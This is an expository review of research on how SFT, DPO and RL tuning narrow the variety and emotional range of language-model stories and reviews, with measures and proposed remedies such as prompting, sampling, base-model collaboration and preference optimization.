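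The objection about weddings also applies to the branching factor, which counts the ways a story can continue, not the endings it can reach. A story with a high branching factor could still have only one possible ending.

Token-level and answer-level variety can also fall by different amounts. For Zephyr, a model tuned by SFT and then DPO, Liu reports an average token entropy of 1.175 nats for the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. These are equivalent to choosing among about 3.2, 2.9 and 2.2 equally likely tokens. Zephyr's token entropy fell by a third and its number of answer clusters by only 14%, even though Liu describes DPO as keeping much of the token entropy while collapsing the variety of answers. However, the base model's 9.28 clusters were close to the maximum of ten, one for each answer, so the count may understate how varied the base model's answers were.

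### Which stage removes the variety?

The table gives the share of the base model's variety that remained after each stage. The rows use different measures, so they show when each model lost variety but shouldn't be used to rank the models. The first three rows come from Karouzos and colleagues, the next two from Liu's cluster counts, and the last from Li and colleagues.

| Model | What varies | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
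|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | meaning, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | meaning, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | meaning, 15 tasks | – | – | 93% |
| Zephyr 7B | short factual answers | 93% | 86% | 86% |
| Tulu 3 8B | short factual answers | 95% | – | 98% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | style of story continuations | 83% | 37% | 43% |

No single training stage causes the collapse in every model. Liu attributes it to DPO because, in Zephyr, the share of questions with a single cluster rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage. But SFT and DPO each reduced the number of clusters by about the same amount. Tulu 3's developers also used DPO, and that model showed almost no net change.

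Karouzos and colleagues think the training examples matter more than the method. Their best evidence is the Instruct model. Its SFT stage started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost most of its variety, and training on responses from a wider set of sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO, kept nearly all of its variety. Its stories also improved little, since a GPT judge preferred them to the base model's only about half the time.

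For stories, Karouzos and colleagues took prompts from r/WritingPrompts and reported the Vendi score, an estimate of how many truly different texts a set contains. It starts from a table of similarities between the $n$ texts, divides it by $n$ and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

A set of identical texts scores 1, and a set of $n$ texts with nothing in common scores $n$. Two stories with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as about 1.4 stories. By this measure, 16 stories from the base model counted as 6.9, while 16 from either the Think or the Instruct model counted as about 2.6.

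The stories were highly repetitive, but they weren't copies. A classifier that checks whether one text contradicts another still rated them as contradictory on balance. Two stories about a lighthouse keeper would score as similar in meaning even if one keeper drowned and the other didn't. The Think model's vocabulary also became more varied, with its score for distinct phrases rising from 0.23 to 0.80. The base model's low score may partly reflect text that repeats itself, which is common at the temperature of 0.6 used here. None of these scores measures mood, so 2.6 different stories could contain one mood or several.

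### Five continuations of the same opening

The last row of the table comes from the test closest to measuring repetition in fiction. Li and colleagues compared the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote for the same story opening.

| Relative to Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance among the five | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Average distance between two | 1.14 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

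This test measured style, not emotion, because the distances come from a model trained to recognise how something is written regardless of its content. Two continuations in the same style can differ in mood, as when a calm narrator reports a birth in one and a death in the other.

The evidence that DPO narrowed the style is good, because variance fell by more than half between SFT and DPO, and continuations from the two stages were roughly similar in length. The change at SFT is less clear, because variance fell while the average distance rose. That can happen if very large differences become rarer and moderate ones more common. The base model's continuations were also much shorter, which makes their style harder to estimate and may have inflated their variance.

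Some of the apparent loss at SFT may come from the prompt. When Li and colleagues gave Base the writing instruction as plain text, the variance of style across different *New Yorker* stories fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70, without any further training. The SFT model's figure was 0.52. In the other two collections, the instruction had little effect on Base. Li and colleagues didn't repeat this control for the five continuations of one opening.

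The verdict also depends on the comparison. Every tuned checkpoint had lost most of Base's variety across *New Yorker* stories, but Base was too varied compared with human text, with about six times the human variance in the main results. SFT had 0.84 times the human variance, close to the human level, and DPO had 0.49 times. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines collapse with human text as the target, so one might say that only DPO caused a collapse. But when Li and colleagues used eight sentences from every text to remove the effect of length, SFT was already at 0.44. The human stories also came from many authors, so a single writer's stories would probably fall below 1 as well.

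### Did different stories converge?

The tuned model's continuations of texts from Li and colleagues' three collections had nearly equal affective charge, which is the best evidence that emotion converged. Style converged even more. On a measure of distance between two sets of texts, the human collections differed from each other by up to 0.61, while the final model's continuations differed by at most 0.01.

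These are averages for whole collections, so the model's stories about funerals and weddings could still differ in mood.

The most direct evidence of repetition in emotion is still the book reviews, where all ten of Llama-2-13b-chat's reviews of a book usually agreed. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for stories, but Li and colleagues could calculate it from data they already have. They could measure how much affective charge, or the share of sad sentences, varies among the five continuations of each opening at each stage.

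### Can one answer contain several?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) suggest in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that variety may instead be lost because tuned models combine into one answer the useful content that base models spread across several. If someone asks how to manage their time better, five answers from a base model might suggest a calendar, a to-do list, fewer meetings, an earlier start and something irrelevant. A tuned model might give the same answer all five times, with all four useful suggestions in it. A user who reads only one answer would learn more from the tuned model, even though its answers vary less.

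They tested this on 434 questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Tuning made repeated answers to the same question more alike. On the disputed topics, the average share of words two answers had in common rose from 0.17 to 0.36. The average answer grew from 37 words to 412. Most of the base model's answers took one side, whereas the tuned model more often presented both, and did so consistently. On the open-ended requests, when a base answer contained something the tuned answer lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base answer unhelpful.

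Lake and colleagues call this a move from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one response covers the range of reasonable views. By the same reasoning, an assistant that is 80% sure of something should say "probably" every time, instead of "yes" four times out of five and "no" once.

The argument is convincing for questions like these, but the evidence is limited. The models are small and old, and GPT-4 judged both what was missing and whether it was helpful. An answer eleven times as long will also cover more almost automatically.

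Karouzos and colleagues later tested part of the argument on newer models, using tasks with answers that a program can check. They measured variety among all the answers and then among only the correct ones, which would have stayed as varied as before if tuning had merely removed mistakes. Removing mistakes explained most of the loss of variety on one set of programming problems, where less than 10% of the loss remained among the correct answers. It explained less than half of the loss on mathematics, where 57–64% remained, and little of it on a test of following instructions, where 83% remained. They did not test whether tuning also merges several good answers into one.

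Neither study settles the matter for fiction. Lake and colleagues excluded creative writing, and a story has no correct answer to filter by. Some of the base model's variety is certainly worthless, since incoherent stories can differ from each other in endless ways. The GPT judge's strong preference for the tuned stories fits that view. But the judge compared stories in pairs, and those comparisons don't measure how many good and different stories the base model could write.

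The idea of combining answers applies to some kinds of emotional text. A book review can praise the characters and criticise the plot, so ten balanced reviews could contain the same praise and criticism as five favourable and five hostile ones. A two-label classifier might mark all ten as positive and miss the criticism. A summary can likewise report that some people were angry and others relieved.

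It works much less well for a story, which normally has one ending. A model can't combine a version in which the patient dies with one in which she recovers, and a bittersweet ending would be a third possibility that doesn't contain the other two. A long novel can give its characters different fates, and a story can move through fear, anger and relief before it ends. Even so, readers will remember whether the patient died or recovered, and five nearly identical versions give them only one outcome.

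A tuned model could still combine several moods in a story before its ending. If it puts the moods that a base model spreads over five stories into each one, each tuned story should contain a wider mix of emotions than a base story, and the five tuned stories should be more alike. If tuning only removes moods, the mix within each story should stay the same or shrink. The tuned Olmo 3 continuations have a wider mix overall, but that figure pools all the stories, so it can't show which explanation is right.

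## Whether the lost emotional range can be recovered

Tuning may have destroyed a model's ability to write in certain moods, or it may only have made those moods rare. A new prompt or sampling setting might bring back a rare mood, but only more training could restore a lost ability. The book reviews suggest that the moods are only rare. Llama-2-13b-chat usually praised a book in all ten reviews, but when the prompt asked for hostile reviews, most of its reviews of each book were hostile. A convincing tragedy is harder to write than a hostile review, though, so this result may not extend to tragedy.

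### Grief without the word "grief"

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested whether models detect emotions that a text never names. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that convey eight emotions only through events and behaviour. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a man's photo and a small urn.

As a model processed each scene, Keeman recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A simple classifier, called a probe, then predicted the scene's emotion from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the model's activations contain information about the emotion. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.988 for the base version of Llama-3-8B and 0.981 for the instruction-tuned version, a difference well within the margin of error. Results were similar for a smaller Llama model and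 for Gemma-2-9B, with the base version slightly ahead each time.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, found similar results with short Reddit-style messages. Their probes, which chose among seven labels, were right 76% of the time for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 74% for the tuned version. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 76% and 77%.

These results make it unlikely that tuning erases a model's grasp of emotion, at least in models of this size. But they concern how models read, and a probe can find information that a model never uses when it writes. Recognising grief in a paragraph is also much easier than sustaining it for twenty pages without melodrama. Zhang and Zhong found a gap between the emotions models represent and those they express. Joy and surprise lay close together in the models' activations, but their replies often expressed joy and rarely surprise.

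### One line of instruction

Zhang and Zhong also tested system prompts, standing instructions given before a conversation. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B answered the same messages with no system prompt, with the prompt "You are very emotional", and with a prompt to stay calm and composed. A larger Qwen model labelled the emotion in each reply.

With no system prompt, 83% of Qwen3-4B's replies to neutral messages were neutral, as were 88% of Llama's. The emotional prompt cut these shares to 21% and 33%. The calm prompt left them at 84% and 83%, which suggests that both models were calm by default.

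The emotional prompt didn't widen the range evenly. For each emotion, Zhang and Zhong report recall, the share of messages with that emotion that received a reply in kind, and precision, the share of replies with that emotion that answered such a message. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of replies with an emotion per message with it. For sadness in Qwen3-4B, this ratio rose from 1.1 (0.564/0.504) to 6.5 (0.949/0.146), so sad replies became almost six times as common. The increase in Llama was about the same. Surprise and disgust became rarer in both models.

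Only about 15% of the models' sad replies answered a sad message. One line can evidently move a model out of its neutral default, but these two models shifted towards a single emotion. Sympathy is often a sensible response to a user's anger, but an angry character in a story may need to stay angry.

### Sad on request and sad by default

A model may write a good sad story when asked for one but never when asked only for a story. In the film synopses that Tian and colleagues collected, the arcs Riches to Rags and Oedipus made up 23.9% of the human plots and 3.0% of GPT-4's, though nobody had told GPT-4 to avoid them. The human figure is the natural rate for recent English-language films, and the rate would be different for war novels or fairy tales.

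Naming a mood in the prompt helps only users who want that mood. For moods to appear at a natural rate, developers have to change the model's default behavior, or a program has to choose the moods.

### Higher temperatures and celebrity reviewers

The least invasive remedies change only how people sample from the model. For the book reviews, Wu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5. They also varied top-p, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, from 0.90 to 1. They scored sentiment directly, so their tests cover emotion as well as wording.

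Raising the temperature changed vocabulary far more than sentiment. With top-p at 1, an increase from 0.5 to 1.2 raised the number of different words in GPT-3.5's reviews by a third, from 15,841 to 21,059, but the reviews stayed almost uniformly positive. This would be expected if a positive verdict is nearly certain. Suppose the odds of praise are 99 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and the model makes the verdict in a single choice. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers the odds only to about 21 to 1.

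Higher sampling settings made the reviews incoherent before they balanced the sentiment. At a temperature of 1.5 and a top-p of 1, only 51% of Llama-2-13b-chat's reviews were coherent enough to pass the perplexity filter. The garbled reviews that Wu and colleagues print are still full of praise for things like "vivid and dazzling color". They also tried lowering the temperature from 10 to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens, which should have made the reviews more varied, but sentiment and topics varied less than at a constant 1.2.

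Asking for the review in a celebrity's voice worked better. For Llama-2-13b-chat, the share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82.1% to 58.1%, compared with 2.8% for human-written reviews. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it fell only slightly, from 100% to 98.9% and 97.6%. The celebrity prompt doesn't specify a tone, so it partly changed the default tone.

### Asking for a particular plot

Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 write outlines and expand them into stories. In one version, the prompt also specified the story's arc, the number of major rises and falls, and the hero's state at the beginning and end. Readers compared sets of stories written with and without these specifications. They judged the sets with them more diverse overall in 68% of cases and the sets without them in 23%.

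The paper's 45% improvement is the difference between these win rates, so it doesn't mean the stories became 45% more varied. The published percentages are all consistent with a total of only 22 comparisons. Readers judged the diversity of themes, settings, conflicts and characters, but not of emotions.

A separate test checked how often GPT-4 delivered the arc it was supposed to write.

| Requested arc | Ending | Stories that followed it |
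|---|---|---|
| Riches to Rags | low | 33% |
| Oedipus | low | 64% |
| Icarus | low | 67% |
| Cinderella | high | 33% |
| Double Man in a Hole | high | 54% |
| Rags to Riches | high | 57% |
| Man in a Hole | high | 71% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 struggles with plots of decline. Its Riches to Rags result fits that conclusion, but GPT-4 apparently followed requests for unhappy endings about as reliably as requests for happy ones, with a simple average of 55% for the three arcs that end badly and 54% for the four that end well. Inability is therefore a poor explanation for how rarely it wrote unhappy endings unasked.

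A program could aim for the natural rate by drawing an arc at random for each story, with the frequencies of the human films, and requesting it. At GPT-4's success rates, requests for Riches to Rags and Oedipus would produce those arcs in

$$0.146 \times 0.33 + 0.093 \times 0.64 \approx 0.11$$

or 11% of all stories, not counting any that landed there by mistake. That is more than three times GPT-4's default rate and less than half the human one.

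Tian and colleagues also tried to raise the tension. They had GPT-4 mark the point of no return, the major setback and the climax in its outline before it wrote the story. Readers ranked three versions of each story and put the one written this way first for suspense 48% of the time, compared with 8% for the one written from a plain outline. For how much emotion the stories provoked, the figures were 39% and 15%.

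The third version replaced GPT-4's setbacks and climaxes with ones by human writers. Readers ranked this version first for emotion most often (48% of the time), but the human-written events sometimes made the plot illogical.

### Asking for several answers and their odds

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which changes the prompt, as a remedy for typicality bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of prompting a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A program then picks one joke at random according to those probabilities. A model prompted for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but a typical list of jokes contains some variety.

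For fiction, the model could list five possible endings with a probability for each, and a program could then pick one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gave the tragic ending a probability of 0.3, the program would pick it about three times in ten, even if the model almost never wrote tragedies by default. The method could in principle restore a natural rate of tragic endings without users having to ask for them, provided that the stated probabilities are realistic.

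In one comparison, asking for probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports the share of possible answers to simple questions that a model covered when it could give up to 100. With the original verbalized-sampling prompt, Llama 8B covered 89% and GPT-4o 78%. When the prompt simply asked for all the answers, they covered 92% and 93%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from asking for many answers at once. The test didn't involve emotion.

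### Letting the base model choose some of the words

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined a base model with its tuned version while generating text. In a first test with Llama-3-8B, ten replies to the same message fell into 8.1 groups by meaning on average for the base model and 2.6 for the tuned one. However, the tuned replies had an average reward-model score of 7.6, compared with 1.3 for the base replies.

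In the combined system, a rule determines which model supplies the next token. In the best version, the tuned model supplies it when that model's most likely token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model supplies it if its own most likely token has a probability below a set threshold, and the tuned model does if not. After "The keeper's name was", many names are possible, so a base model would give each one a low probability and would therefore supply the name. A higher threshold means more of the text comes from the base model.

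The base model contributes most near the start of a text. This is useful for stories, because tuning narrows the first lines most.

Wang and colleagues measured emotion in stories, using the methods of Tian and colleagues. Across repeated samples, the combined system's stories varied more in arousal and in the position of their turning points than the tuned model's did at similar quality. Arousal is the intensity of an emotion, not whether it is positive or negative, so the stories could still all end happily. The test measured quality by perplexity under the tuned model, which favors predictable prose. Human judges preferred the combined system for both diversity and quality, but they read answers to general prompts and chat messages rather than these stories.

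If the threshold gives the base model too much control, the text may stop too early. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting such texts by their length and generating them again. The method also needs access to a base model, which has its own emotional biases. The Olmo 3 base model wrote far more conflict than human authors did, so anyone using the method would have to compare its output with human stories to find a threshold that produces a natural rate of conflict.

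### Preferring the unusual good answer

Sampling and prompting can't fully repair the loss of variety, because training data and learned weights also shape it (*PRISM*, 2026). *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how the training pairs for DPO are chosen. A common approach is to sample many responses to a prompt, prefer the one with the highest reward and reject the one with the lowest. This method instead prefers the most unusual of the high-reward responses and rejects the most ordinary of the low-reward ones.

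A setting called ρ determines how wide these two groups are. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the preferred response can have any reward from 7 to 10, and the rejected one any reward from 0 to 3. A tragic ending with a reward of 8 could then become the preferred response even if several happy endings scored 9. The method couldn't help if the reward model gave every tragic ending a 5, because none would fall in the preferred range.

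In their main fiction test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, the lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than after ordinary DPO, and their reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model often repeated "witness" and "global", while the new model's words included "ominous", "wistful" and "ennui". That looks like a wider range of moods, but they did not measure mood.

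The gain was smaller in full stories. An unchanged Llama model turned each list into a paragraph, and the 16 paragraphs for a title contained about 814 different words with the new method and 708 with DPO, a gain of 15% with a 2% lower reward. At a ρ of 50%, the gain was 30% and the reward was 7% lower.

Lanchantin and colleagues want all high-reward responses to be about equally likely, which isn't the same as matching how often people write each kind. Their method accepts any measure of how unusual a response is, so developers could choose preference pairs by valence instead of word probability. Krasitskii and colleagues' weaker KL penalty on emotional words raised the variance of sentiment, though only in summaries. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning with mode tokens, which steer the model towards different kinds of answer. A program could pick a token at random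 for each story, but different tokens may not produce different moods.

### Training on enough human answers

The most direct way to reach a human rate is to train on what many people wrote. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, measures variety by the chance $C$ that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divides the model's figure by the human one:

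$$C = \sum_k p_k^2 \qquad\qquad R = \frac{C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{human}}}$$

If people wrote happy, bittersweet and tragic endings 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, $C$ would be 0.34. A model with shares of 90%, 9% and 1% would have a $C$ of 0.82, so $R$ would be about 2.4. An $R$ above 1 means too little variety, and an $R$ below 1 means too much.

The researchers fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on people's answers to three social surveys. Before this training, three of the four models had a median $R$ between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of human variety on every survey. In a second experiment, which used solutions to programming problems, the Qwen models started out more varied than humans and the Gemma models less varied, and both moved towards the human level.

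A theorem in the paper explains why enough data should work in either direction:

$$\left|C_{\text{model}} - C_{\text{human}}\right| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(\text{human} \,\|\, \text{model})}$$

A model that closely matches the distribution of human answers must be about as varied as people are. SFT therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's output, though it did in the Think branch of Olmo 3.

Fine-tuning on too few examples can move a model further from human variety. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to human variety, then reached an $R$ of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. The 360 Goodreads reviews that Wu and colleagues used for fine-tuning may have been too few to correct Llama-2-13b-chat's bias toward praise, although reviews and survey answers are very different tasks.

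These experiments didn't measure emotion, and $R$ alone couldn't detect a wrong mood. In the example above, a model that wrote tragic endings 40% of the time and happy ones 30% would have an $R$ of exactly 1. A survey question also has only a few possible answers, so a few thousand examples help a lot, whereas a story prompt has countless possible answers.

The natural rate of emotional content depends on which stories are collected. Stories in *The New Yorker* are far more emotionally charged than those on StoryStar, and a model trained on StoryStar would learn its amateur prose as well as its moods.
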